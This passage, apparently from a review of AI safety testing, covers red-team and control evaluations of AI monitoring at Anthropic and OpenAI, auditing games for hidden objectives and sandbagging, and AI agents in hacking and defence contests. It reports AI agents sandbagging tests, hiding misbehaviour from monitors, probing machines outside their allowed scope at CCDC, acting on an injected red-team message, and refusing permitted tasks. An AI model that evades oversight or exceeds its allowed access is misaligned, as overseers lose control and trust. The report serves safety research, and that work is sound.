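A red team that is too strong causes a less serious mistake, in which the developer adopts safeguards it doesn't need yet and gets less work out of its models. Some evidence suggests that skilled people were too strong in this sense during 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, ran with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in those months. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026),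 METR concluded that models at all four companies could start small unauthorised operations of their own. But David Rein, the METR researcher who played the attacker inside Anthropic, found that the models were "comically bad" at key parts of the process and couldn't do meaningful damage for now.

Seven months later, Rein (2026) wrote in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that AI systems still seemed relatively bad at hiding what they had done. Recent incidents, in which AI agents hacked other companies, had left plenty of evidence in logs and in the models' written reasoning. That is encouraging, but people can only examine the incidents that someone noticed, which would exclude any that were hidden well.

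"At least as capable" also treats ability as a single quantity, a weakness it shares with player ratings. A person may plan better than the model and know more about office politics, while the model reads code faster and never gets tired. Red would have to match the model at every skill that matters for an attack, and nobody has a complete list of those skills.

The assumption becomes even weaker once models can outthink people. A failed attack by human experts would then be very weak evidence about what the model could do. Having the model play Red itself would match the abilities exactly, but this works only if the model tries its best. A model working against its overseers would have a reason to attack badly in the test, to make weak safeguards look strong. Organisers could also give a weaker Red extra time, more information or an easier target, though they would have to guess how much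 help makes up for the difference in ability. A good result from human testers therefore holds only for a limited time, and developers need to repeat the test, or find another kind of evidence, as models improve.

The test also needs a realistic target, even if the attacker is a perfect stand-in. Olmo and colleagues point out that developers typically run these tests in purpose-built environments, while the chances to do harm in real use depend on particular code, services and tasks. They therefore call the usual results indirect evidence and propose tests under conditions much closer to real use.

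### Games about hidden traits

In an auditing game, one team gives a model a hidden trait and other teams try to find it. This tests whether investigators could discover that something is wrong with a model, while a control game tests whether they could contain it. The organisers know what the trait is, which they wouldn't if the model's bad aims had arisen by accident.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran such a game at Anthropic and described it in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. The red team trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and four blue teams investigated without knowing what it was. The three teams with access to the model's inner workings and training data all found the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, as a customer would, and didn't find it. This suggests that access matters a great deal, although only one team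 lacked it, and its failure might also have been bad luck.

The UK AI Security Institute's game was harder for the blue team. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how Red prepared five models, some of which hid part of their ability. Deliberately doing badly on a test in this way is called sandbagging. Blue could question the models, examine their inner workings and train them further, but couldn't reliably tell which ones were sandbagging. Extra training brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This matters for having a model play Red, because its overseers would need to know whether it was trying.

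Both games also use traits that researchers planted on purpose as stand-ins for traits that develop during ordinary training. The planted traits may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, and no one yet has enough natural examples to compare.

### Who may play, and who may publish

The organisers of Anthropic's auditing game chose what each team could see, but when outsiders test a company's real safeguards, the company makes that choice. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Outside evaluators used to get a finished model shortly before its release, but some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while a company is using the model internally. Many risks also depend on the company's own procedures, which nobody can test from outside.

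In early 2026 Rein, of METR, spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. METR (2026) reported that he found several new vulnerabilities, none of which severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic received a 26-page account, and only some of his colleagues saw a redacted copy. METR published more detailed findings in May.

In a similar exercise at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research examined the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*). They could read OpenAI's code, the monitor's settings and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. They found several previously unknown weaknesses in the system as it stood on 21 July.

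OpenAI has since said that it patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but METR hasn't evaluated that claim (Reuters, *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*, 2026). The exercise also didn't cover changes that OpenAI was already making to the system.

Only part of the result is public. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), OpenAI staff received a 61-page report, the leaders of METR and Redwood received a redacted 38-page version, and METR had agreed beforehand to publish only a brief account. OpenAI could remove anything it judged confidential, and METR had no independent right to describe what was missing. Outsiders therefore can't judge how serious the flaws were and must rely on OpenAI's account of the repairs. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full list of flaws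 would help attackers.

The arrangement Anthropic announced in October 2026 goes further. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes "employee-like access" for a METR team and says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company can't veto their conclusions. However, Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

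Redactions can still remove a lot of evidence. One example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research rather than about control. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the removal and to list the important evidence it couldn't discuss, so readers at least know how far they are relying on METR's judgement.

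OpenAI followed in November with four "embedded assessors", which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their tasks and terms differ:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are investigating whether models try to subvert the measures meant to keep them or their successors safe, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently.
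- Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that it takes no payment, that OpenAI must approve its staff, and that it can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and error. It chooses its own priorities, but only within that run and the agreed access.
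- Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. To Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, this looks much like contract work.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce writes that its access isn't comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have very narrow scopes and can't read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, which OpenAI set up voluntarily, but says it doesn't meet Altman's promise.

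Giving testers narrow access can weaken the conclusions of a control game. An AI agent working inside a company may be able to read code, documents or messages that an outside tester can't. A tester playing that agent then knows less than the agent would, so a failed attack no longer gives an upper limit on the risk. The testers at OpenAI in July could at least read the code and the monitor's settings. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on another test of the monitoring, which could also show whether the repairs worked.

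## Are AI attackers better than human attackers?

As of the end of 2026, AI agents attack faster and more cheaply than people, and they solve nearly every problem in contests of easy or medium difficulty. The best people were still ahead on the hardest problems in the latest direct comparisons, but most of those comparisons are too old to be strong evidence about current models.

A contest ranking can hide these differences. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* explains that the hardest challenges at the BSides San Francisco CTF are worth up to ten times as many points as the easiest, and that speed decides ties. An agent that solves 20 easy puzzles in an hour can therefore rank below a team that spends two days on three hard ones. A comparison of AI and human attackers needs to measure speed, the number of challenges solved, the hardest one solved and the cost separately.

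### The contests of 2025

Anthropic entered its model Claude in seven competitions in 2025. Two of them tested defence, and the other five were puzzle CTFs. Anthropic reports these results:

| Puzzle CTF | Challenges solved | Place |
|---|---|---|
| PicoCTF, for high school students (March) | 32 of 41 | 297th of 10,460 |
| Hack The Box, AI against humans (March) | 19 of 20 | 30th of 161 |
| PlaidCTF, expert level (April) | None | Unplaced |
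| DEF CON qualifier, expert level (April) | None | Unplaced |
| Airbnb, for invited technology companies (June) | 15 of 30 | 39th of about 180 |

Claude was fast on the challenges it could solve. At Airbnb's contest, it solved 13 challenges in the first hour and was in fourth place, but it solved only two more over the next two days. At the contest run by Hack The Box, a company that sells hacking training, Claude started 32 minutes late. Anthropic calculates that it would have finished 22nd if it had started on time, and that it matched the fastest human team for about the first 17 minutes. Several copies of Claude worked on different challenges at once, which explains part of the speed.

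About 70% of the teams that entered PlaidCTF also solved nothing, so the two zeros are less bad than they look. The PicoCTF result looks slightly better than it is, because nearly 4,000 of the 10,460 teams never solved a challenge.

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, organised the March contest with Hack The Box and then tracked several agents in a larger one. In March, four of the seven agents it evaluated solved 19 of the 20 challenges, and the best agent came 20th. Shapira, a CTF player, points out in a review of the evidence, *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (2026), that 20th place was in the top 5% of the 403 registered teams but only the top 13% of those that solved at least one challenge.

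The agents did much worse in the bigger contest, Cyber Apocalypse. The best agent solved 20 of 62 challenges and came 859th, and the others solved between two and five. Many of the challenges required players to work with a remote machine, but most of the agents had been built to work on files on their own computer, according to The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*. Palisade also estimated that the agents had a 50% chance of solving challenges that took the top human teams about 78 minutes.

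Some of these results depend on elicitation, the effort spent getting an AI model to perform as well as it can. At PicoCTF, Claude made its slowest progress while a researcher copied challenges into a chat window by hand, and did far better once it could use ordinary security tools itself. But more effort doesn't always help much. In the March contest, a team that had spent about 500 hours building its agent and a team that had spent 17 hours improving prompts for existing agents finished 13 places apart.

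### Teams with AI against teams without it

In November 2025 Hack The Box gave the same 36 challenges to teams that used AI and teams that didn't. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of teams without it. Among the top 5% of teams the ratio fell to 1.69, though the best AI teams worked three to four times faster. A human team was the only one to finish all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32.

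AI probably doesn't account for the whole 3.2 gap. Teams weren't randomly assigned to groups, and a team that sets up an agent is likely to be more motivated than the average entrant. If so, the gap should shrink among the strongest teams, which are all motivated, and it did. It would also shrink if AI helped weak players more than strong ones. But Shapira reports that some of the weaker AI teams were 12.5% slower, apparently because they followed their agents into dead ends.

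The human team's perfect score is also weaker evidence than it seems. Shapira reports 958 human-only teams and 120 with AI, so the human side had about eight times as many chances to include an exceptional team.

Hack The Box published further figures from its 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, where teams could register separate accounts for their agents. Agents had 2.7% of the accounts and submitted 4.2% of the flags. Seventeen of the top 25 teams used at least one agent, compared with 33 of the top 100. Hack The Box doesn't claim that agents put those teams at the top, and strong teams may adopt new tools earlier. The 4.2% may well be too low a measure of AI's contribution, since a player who got an answer from a chatbot and submitted it personally would presumably count as human.

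The contest as a whole has also sped up. The median solution arrived 26 hours after the start in 2024 and 13.8 hours after the start in 2026. The number of teams that finished every challenge rose from two to 15. Better AI would produce this pattern, but the number and mix of challenges, the entrants, their preparation and their tools also changed over those two years. Nobody can separate these causes with Hack The Box's data.

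The company also has a commercial interest in the answer. It sells training to human hackers, and its chief executive, Haris Pylarinos, says the data show that human judgment and technical skill are becoming "more important, not less". The counts may be accurate, but they don't establish his claim. To find out how much human skill adds, someone would have to run the same agents with and without skilled people helping them.

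### Agents alone against people with AI

Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) came closer to such a test in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*. They held a 24-hour CTF at a university, with 17 new challenges whose solutions no model could have seen in training. Of the 95 participants, 41 joined the study and worked with an AI assistant that recorded their messages. Twelve AI agents attempted the same challenges without human help. Each agent combined one of three Claude models with one of four agent frameworks, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps.

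The best combination solved 12 challenges and scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, which would have placed it second if ranked with the human teams. It cost $96.32 in model fees. Strong agents also needed about a fifth as much total running time as people.

That was the best result among 12 combinations of model and framework, and the worst combination solved one challenge. Both the model and the framework made a large difference. On the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the four frameworks solved 12, 11, 7 and 3 challenges. The best framework also solved only 3 when it ran on Haiku 3.5, an older and smaller model. Testing only one of the weaker combinations would have made AI agents look like little threat.

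The human opponents were mostly students. Of the 41, 17 had never played in a CTF and only three rated as experts. The players had AI too, but many used it badly. Teams handed it more of the work as the contest went on, and the less experienced players gave vague instructions or kept repeating a question, hoping for a better answer. Tang and colleagues conclude that the people were often the bottleneck. The study is good evidence that a well-built agent gets more out of a model than a typical student does, but weak evidence about how agents compare with experts.

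Agents did better than people at cryptography and at forensics, which here meant recovering evidence from files. They did worse at reverse engineering, or working out what a program does without its source code. One agent used up its budget trying to open a program that needed a screen, in an environment without one.

A person can end that kind of loop with one sentence. Tang and colleagues asked the developers of the best agent to retry the five challenges it had failed, giving it occasional hints and help. Together, the developers and the agent solved two more, enough for first place. But the developers knew by then where the agent had gone wrong, and a human team might also have benefited from a second try at the challenges it had failed.

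### Easy contests and hard ones in 2026

At the 2025 BSides San Francisco CTF, only the winning team came close to solving every challenge. In 2026, 16 teams solved them all, and at least 25 teams solved each one. An Include Security author who played in both years writes that the top ten teams had automated the whole process and that most challenges were solved within minutes of their release. The author came fifth in 2025, playing alone, and estimates that they would have come about 75th in 2026 without AI.

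A $100-a-month subscription was enough to solve almost every challenge, but not to win the contest. So many teams got full marks that their ranking depended on speed, and they could get faster by paying to run more agents. Players now disagree about whether an open contest like this is still fair.

Agents may remember some older puzzles instead of solving them. Shapira describes an experiment called CTFusion, in which agents solved 14.4% of a public set of challenges but only 6.3% of unreleased ones in live contests. With web search, one agent's score on the public set rose from 12.6% to 24.1%, and the logs contained 63 cases of it copying a flag. Live contests mostly avoid this problem, although Include Security warns that easy challenges are often minor variations on published ones.

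AI has made slower progress in the hardest hacking contests. At DEF CON in August 2025, players solved two challenges with major help from language models but found them little use on the rest. According to Include Security's 2026 account, most challenges at that level are still beyond an agent working alone. In July 2026, an AI entrant came 18th in the general division of the final of Codegate, a leading hacking contest in South Korea. The Korean news report by 유 (2026), *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*, concludes that AI hasn't yet overtaken human strategy and judgment on complex problems. It also attributes the winners' success to their strategy of combining several AI models.

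The car-hacking contest at DEF CON 34, in August 2026, had a similar winner. A team from the security company Autocrypt used several AI agents and solved every challenge in 25 of the 50 hours available, according to ThreatCluster's *AUTOCRYPT Secures First Place at DEF CON 34 Automotive Hacking Competition* (2026), which is based on the company's announcement. Autocrypt had come third the year before, so its team was experienced. At this level, the results from the summer of 2026 favour skilled people who use agents over agents alone, but they don't show how well those people would have done without agents.

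### Why RAND wants tests with active defenders

In an earlier RAND study of whether AI helps people attack computers, participants had eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. They almost never solved the harder challenges, and the chatbots made no statistically significant difference. In 2026 RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that runs commands on a computer, using Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Its instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people intervened only when a process got stuck.

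The retest used newer models than the first study, and they did the work themselves instead of only advising a person. The retest can't show which change mattered more, but a novice who can install the agent now has abilities that technically trained people lacked a year earlier. The recorded times might be slightly too short, because RAND saw one model benefit from what a different model had already done to a target, which saved it time and money.

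Sperisen and colleagues conclude that tests of attacking skill should now include active defenders, meaning people or software that can notice an attack and respond. CTF targets are usually passive, so an agent can make a thousand clumsy attempts and still get full marks, but in a defended network the tenth might expose it.

Passive targets are also becoming too easy. If every good agent solves every challenge, we can no longer tell from the scores which agent is more dangerous. AI may help defenders too, and tests of attack alone don't measure that. However, tests with active defenders cost more and are harder to build. Their results also depend on how good the defenders are, so beating a weak security team is little evidence of an attacker's skill.

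Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) show that AI models are quickly learning to beat passive targets that earlier models could not. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an AISI range that simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reported that by May a newer version had completed this range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. In both ranges, the attacker started with a foothold in the network.

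In September the security firm Irregular published a harder test, made with OpenAI's cooperation. Its 226 challenges used real software and devices with no planted flaws. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 challenges, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database system and an up-to-date phone, among other targets. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult group, and GPT-6 Astra had no success against fully hardened targets. The difficulty labels are only predictions, though, and GPT-6 Astra did better on "hard" challenges (39%) than on "medium" ones (30%).

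Irregular also ran smaller exercises, and one result bears directly on RAND's argument. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% both in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting flaws, up from its predecessor's 94% and 85%. But it barely improved in evasion, scoring 52% against its predecessor's 51%. Evasion in computer security normally means getting past defences unnoticed, which is the skill an active defender would test.

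Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far, has stronger security than the earlier ones and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. If the runs were independent, its true success rate is above about 78%, with 95% confidence. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

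That is cheap for breaking into a company network, but a real intruder would face more obstacles. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that limit what the public version will do. The headline results from both AISI and Irregular compare models with earlier models, so they don't show how a skilled person would have done against the same targets.

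### Attacks on AI models

When the target is an AI model, the attacker's main tool is text, such as a prompt injection or a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to give an answer it should refuse). People did better than software at attacking language models. A review quoted in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) gives figures from an older study, in which people got past one defence 52% of the time and a collection of automated attacks got past it only 8% of the time. Researchers had reason to expect software to do well, because in earlier work on fooling image recognition systems, algorithms that needed little computing power found attacks far more reliably than any person could.

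In 2025, Nasr and colleagues compared human and automated attackers directly as part of their work on 12 published defences. Alongside their automated attacks, they held an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On a selected set of tasks and defences, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants succeeded 100% of the time.

The 100% figure is for the whole crowd. A task counted as broken if anyone managed it, so the figure doesn't mean that a typical participant beat the software. If 500 people tried a task independently, each with a 1% chance of success, at least one would almost always succeed. The crowd's result is still the right one for judging whether a defence can be broken. It is also impressive because the participants had only limited information and feedback about the system they were attacking. But it took hundreds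 of people, and Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that human testing on this scale is expensive.

In a later experiment, *IH-Challenge* (2026), 127 ordinary paid testers working remotely in the United States attacked GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, and a version of it trained to resist such attacks. The testers could refine their attempts as they went.

| Target | Tasks | Average attempts per task | Tasks broken |
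|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 271 | 33 | 36% |
| Version trained to resist | 265 | 52 | 12% |

Each worker received base pay and was asked to attack ten combinations of a model and a type of task. The bounty on each combination grew by $30 for every worker assigned to it, so if all 127 were assigned all ten, the bounties totaled about $38,000. The workers tried harder against the trained version but broke it less often, which suggests that the training helped against attackers of this skill.

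That experiment had no automated attacker, and Franco's study of newer models measured only automated attacks. Their results can't be combined because they used different models, tasks and judges. Nasr and colleagues' result is therefore still the best direct comparison here, but it describes the automated attackers of 2025. Those have probably improved, since Feffer and colleagues got higher success rates when they used a stronger model as the attacker. A new comparison would have to give people and software the same targets and information, and report what each side spent.

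## Can AI agents defend a network as well as people?

In April 2026, a team of AI agents competed in the national final of CCDC, the contest in which each blue team runs a company's network while professionals attack it. The agents finished ahead of four teams of leading US students and behind six. This is probably the best public evidence on the question, though the comparison was uneven in several ways. There have been far fewer tests of AI agents defending networks than attacking them.

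### What live defence demands

A wrong guess at a CTF puzzle only wastes time, but a defender's mistake on a live mail server may stop the company's email. CCDC's scoring reflects this risk. Under NCCDC's *Rules and Requirements* (2025), teams earn points for keeping services running and completing business tasks. They lose points for outages, successful break-ins and using the organisers' recovery services. A thorough report on a break-in can reduce the penalty for it.

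Under the published scoring weights of NECCDC, the north-eastern regional contest, services and business tasks are worth 50% each, and successful attacks can take away up to 50% of the possible total. A team that blocks all outside traffic gets nothing for services, so it ends with only 50 points out of 100 even if it completes every business task and suffers no break-ins. A team that earns 45 points for services and 40 for tasks but loses 25 to attackers finishes higher, with 60.

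The opponent also reacts. UT San Antonio's *Students from the College of AI, Cyber and Computing identify strengths* (2026) describes how the university's team lost its main identity systems, which control who can log in, during the 2026 final and had to rebuild them from scratch while business requests kept coming in. An attacker writing as qweary reports in *Swarnam at NCCDC Nationals* (2026) that the team's firewalls frustrated several experienced attackers on the second day, and that the attackers responded by taking down another essential service.

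A defender can lose a network by missing a single foothold. Attackers who get in usually leave hidden ways to return, and qweary's records list 44 of them on 13 of the San Antonio team's machines. If a defender has an independent 95% chance of finding each one, the probability of finding all 44 is 0.95^44, or about 10%. Defenders can still limit what an intruder does with a foothold, but some footholds are enough to bring down a whole network. At the same final, the red team hid malware in every team's network. According to qweary, only the San Antonio team, which had already found the malware, stayed up when the attackers activated it.

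Finally, the work lasts for days. Language models can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and 16 hours of commands and logs far exceed that limit. An agent therefore needs notes or summaries to remember what it has checked, what it has changed and what looked suspicious earlier.

### Claude's record at CCDC

Anthropic has entered Claude in the contest since 2025. These are the four results for which a placing is available:

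| Event | Place | Opponents beaten |
|---|---|---|
| Western qualifier, February 2025 | 10th of 28 | 18 of 27 |
| Western regional, March 2025 | 6th of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| Western regional, March 2026 | 5th of 9 | 4 of 8 |
| National final, April 2026 | 7th of 11 | 4 of 10 |

In the first event, Anthropic's researchers accidentally gave Claude an outdated version of the tool it used to run commands. For the March 2025 regional, they improved the tool and gave Claude specialised roles, such as securing machines and responding to incidents. Anthropic reports that Claude kept its services running during attacks that damaged the human teams' services more.

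Claude's memory caused some strange failures. The researchers had Claude summarise its progress whenever it neared its text limit, which generally worked. But during the qualifier it eventually drifted into "quasi-philosophical rumination" instead of working, and Anthropic still doesn't fully understand why. At the regional, one server showed a text animation of swimming fish whenever anyone logged on. The animation filled Claude's memory, and when the software summarised it for a fresh copy of Claude, the new copy had no record that it was trying to log on. Claude never got into that server. Keane Lucas, an Anthropic researcher, says in Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* that a person can stop the animation with a keyboard shortcut.

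A year later, two Anthropic research fellows entered a team of 30 to 40 Claude agents in the same regional. The fullest account, *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals* (2026), is also by qweary, who was on the red team there. The AI team did worse than most student teams at both keeping services up and preventing break-ins. But qweary estimates that it answered more business tasks than all the student teams combined. The judges found more than half of its answers nonsensical, made up or incomplete, but the rest may still have helped it finish fifth.

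The agents also damaged their own network. They had printed a letter boasting to the red team about the attacks they had detected, and the red team wrote back suggesting that they look more closely at some of their own services and files. Apparently because of this message, the agents began shutting down services they believed the attackers had compromised. They eventually corrected the mistake, but recovery was slow. People also fall for tricks, and at the national final one student team gave a password to attackers posing as the organisers' volunteers. A team of agents, however, can act on a false belief across a whole network within minutes.

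The agents then scanned and probed the red team's computers. Under national rules, a team is immediately disqualified for offensive activity outside its own network, but here the organisers only talked to the AI team about the rules.

### Who attacked the AI team at the final?

At the national final, the AI team had up to 32 agents and little help from Anthropic's staff. The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, names the team's attackers as David Cowen, a security consultant, and Evan Anderson, who runs a security company.

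Cowen and Anderson also used Claude. They told Claude Code what they wanted in ordinary language, and it organised and carried out the attacks, sometimes while they were out buying lunch. During one lunch trip, an agent noticed that a blue team had installed new software, broke in with the software's default password, and shared the password with the other agents. Cowen and Anderson still gave their agents narrow tasks and watched for serious mistakes.

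Such supervision was useful because the attackers' agents made mistakes too. Dan Borges, who was attacking one of the student teams, found that an agent had started installing malware on his own computer to learn how the malware worked. Other attackers' models refused to interact with a simulated water treatment plant, even though the contest allowed it.

Both sides therefore used Claude, but skilled people directed only the attackers. A loss for the defenders could mean that agents are worse at defence than at attack, or that they do better with an expert in charge. A match in which experts direct the defending agents and the attacking agents work alone would help to separate the two explanations.

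### How much do the placings prove?

The table is weak evidence that Claude's defence got worse after the first event. The result from that event, the qualifier, is the least reliable, because the red team attacked Claude less aggressively than it attacked the human teams. The opponents also became stronger, since teams reach the national final through the regional contests. Beating four of the ten teams there is probably more impressive than beating three of eight at a regional. Claude rose only one place between the two regionals, which could easily be luck.

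Luck matters a great deal in a contest with one result per event. Magill writes in *CCDC* as a former captain of the University of Central Florida team, which won the 2024 national final after a poor first day. In 2026 his team was competing for first place in uptime on the second day when a red team attack cut it off from all its systems. If one attack can decide a team's result, a difference of two or three places is weak evidence of a difference in skill.

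The teams didn't face the same attackers, either. According to qweary, the final had about 30 attackers, with two to four assigned to each blue team. Cowen and Anderson may have been tougher or easier opponents than the people attacking the students.

Other differences favoured the AI team. At both regionals, the students had to defend physical equipment that the AI team did not, including security cameras in 2025 and a camera, a thermal printer and the control panel of a simulated power plant in 2026. At the final, the AI team could run four times as many agents as a student team had members. Comparing costs would be more useful than comparing headcount, because starting another agent is much easier than finding another expert.

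The students also had some AI help. Anthropic gave each student team $100 in Claude credit for the 2026 regional. At the final, Magill writes, the students had only a chat assistant, while the red team could use agents without restriction. The rules also banned student-written tools that relied on outside cloud services. Seventh place is therefore a ranking of agents working largely alone against students who had weaker AI help. Magill thinks blue teams should have AI, but warns them against adopting agents that run commands in the middle of a contest, because these "WILL" destroy their servers.

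The seventh place is also unofficial. CCDC's rules don't rank exhibition teams, and Dakota State University's *DSU wins National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition title* (2026) counts only ten teams in the final. More importantly, the contest compared AI defenders only with students, so it didn't test The Star's conclusion that AI can't yet match seasoned professionals, though that may well be true.

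### Investigating after a break-in

Working professionals judged Find Evil!, a contest for agents that investigate computers after an attack. Each entrant built an agent framework that limits what the model can access and checks its work. SANS Institute, a security training organisation, announced the results in August 2026. *SANS Names the Five Winners of Find Evil!* (2026) reports that 4,413 people registered, 291 teams submitted working code and 123 entries reached the final.

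Ninety practising incident responders ran 1,775 tests on the finalists, or about 14 per entry, and attacked each entry's safeguards before choosing the winners. Almost all the entries blocked attempts to alter the systems under investigation, which could have destroyed the only record of what the intruder did. SANS attributes this result to limits built into the code, which work even when a model does not follow its instructions.

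SANS adds that fabrication was "effectively ruled out", which seems too strong, because an agent that can't change the evidence can still misread it or report something that isn't there. The samples for individual entries are also small. The fifth-placed entry refused all 14 destructive actions in its tests, but the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is still about 19%.

Since nearly every finalist protected the evidence, that can't explain who won. The judges could instead compare how thoroughly the entries investigated, and several of the winners had ways of challenging their own conclusions:

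- Mulder, in first place, required sources for its findings and had a separate stage for challenging them.
- TRUDI, in second place, received a briefing with planted clues, checked them and rejected its own starting assumptions.
- Camel, in third place, could trace findings to the exact commands that produced them.
- Protocol SIFT++, in fifth place, reran its tools to try to refute its findings, and withdrew a false claim about hidden malware.

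The fourth-place team, FindEvil, found two flaws in its own safeguards and published the fixes. Entries that documented their failures generally scored better than those that claimed perfect accuracy. All five winners have released their code. The top two entries were Mulder, built by an AI engineer with no security experience, and TRUDI, built by an incident responder with almost no AI experience.

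AI agents could investigate intrusions much faster than people. Rob Lee, SANS's head of research, demonstrated an early prototype that analysed a compromised system's main drive in under 15 minutes, work that he says usually takes a person at least a week. But SANS's announcement includes no scores for people investigating the same cases. The contest also tested investigation with no active intruder and no business to keep running, so a good result doesn't show that an agent could have defended the network.

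### Does defence lag behind attack?

Researchers have tested AI agents less on defence than on attack. *From Promise to Peril* (2025) found less research on how well language models work for blue teams than for red teams. AISI published many tests of AI attackers in 2026, but its defensive work was mainly advice and an exercise in which its engineers used AI models to look for configuration mistakes on its own research platform.

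It is less clear whether defence also lags. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) put AI agents on both sides of attack/defence CTFs. Defenders repaired flaws 54.3% of the time, while attackers gained initial access 28.3% of the time. The defenders' success rate fell to 23.9% when they also had to keep services available, and to 15.2% when they had to prevent every intrusion. Neither lower rate differed significantly from the attackers' rate. But the percentages are consistent with only 46 trials on each side, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

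Tests that ignore uptime can make AI defenders look much better than they are. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) report that an AI attacker captured 20 of 30 flags on an undefended network but none when AI agents protected every machine. The defenders stopped the attacker by making every server unreachable, and in CCDC they would have lost their points for services.

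Agents that can recognise an attack may still respond badly. *PocketAgents* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to deciding which suspicious behaviour justifies action. It proposes a system that lets agents investigate freely but limits which defensive actions they can request in their reports. Such limits might have prevented some of the damage at the March 2026 regional, where the agents shut down their own services.

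Anthropic expects AI to make defense harder in the near term, partly because an attacker needs to succeed only once and a defender every time, though this reasoning applies mostly to the initial break-in. An intruder who must take 20 more steps inside a closely watched network, with a 95% chance of avoiding detection at each, has a 36% chance of completing them all unnoticed. Evasion was also GPT-6 Astra's main weakness in Irregular's tests, so good monitoring could offset some of the attackers' progress, provided that defenders can respond without breaking their own network.

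The CCDC results are already old for this field. The two models that solved AISI's Zero Energy range came out after the April final. They may defend better than the agents that finished seventh, but Zero Energy tested only attack.

The US Army is already planning for AI defenders. DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that an Army task force has "mapped out" an entire cyber protection team made up of agents. In another project, the Army wants agents to act against intruders automatically. In DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026), an official worries that adversaries could attack the agents themselves and leave the Army more exposed than before. The red team at the March regional carried out a similar attack with a single message.

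## What happens when machines play both sides?

At the CCDC final in April 2026, Claude both attacked and defended, but people still directed the attackers. The research agency DARPA had run a game with no people on either side ten years earlier. Machine-only games have since exposed real flaws and produced far more data than contests between people, but they have also tended to reward staying online rather than skill at attack or defence.

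### The Cyber Grand Challenge

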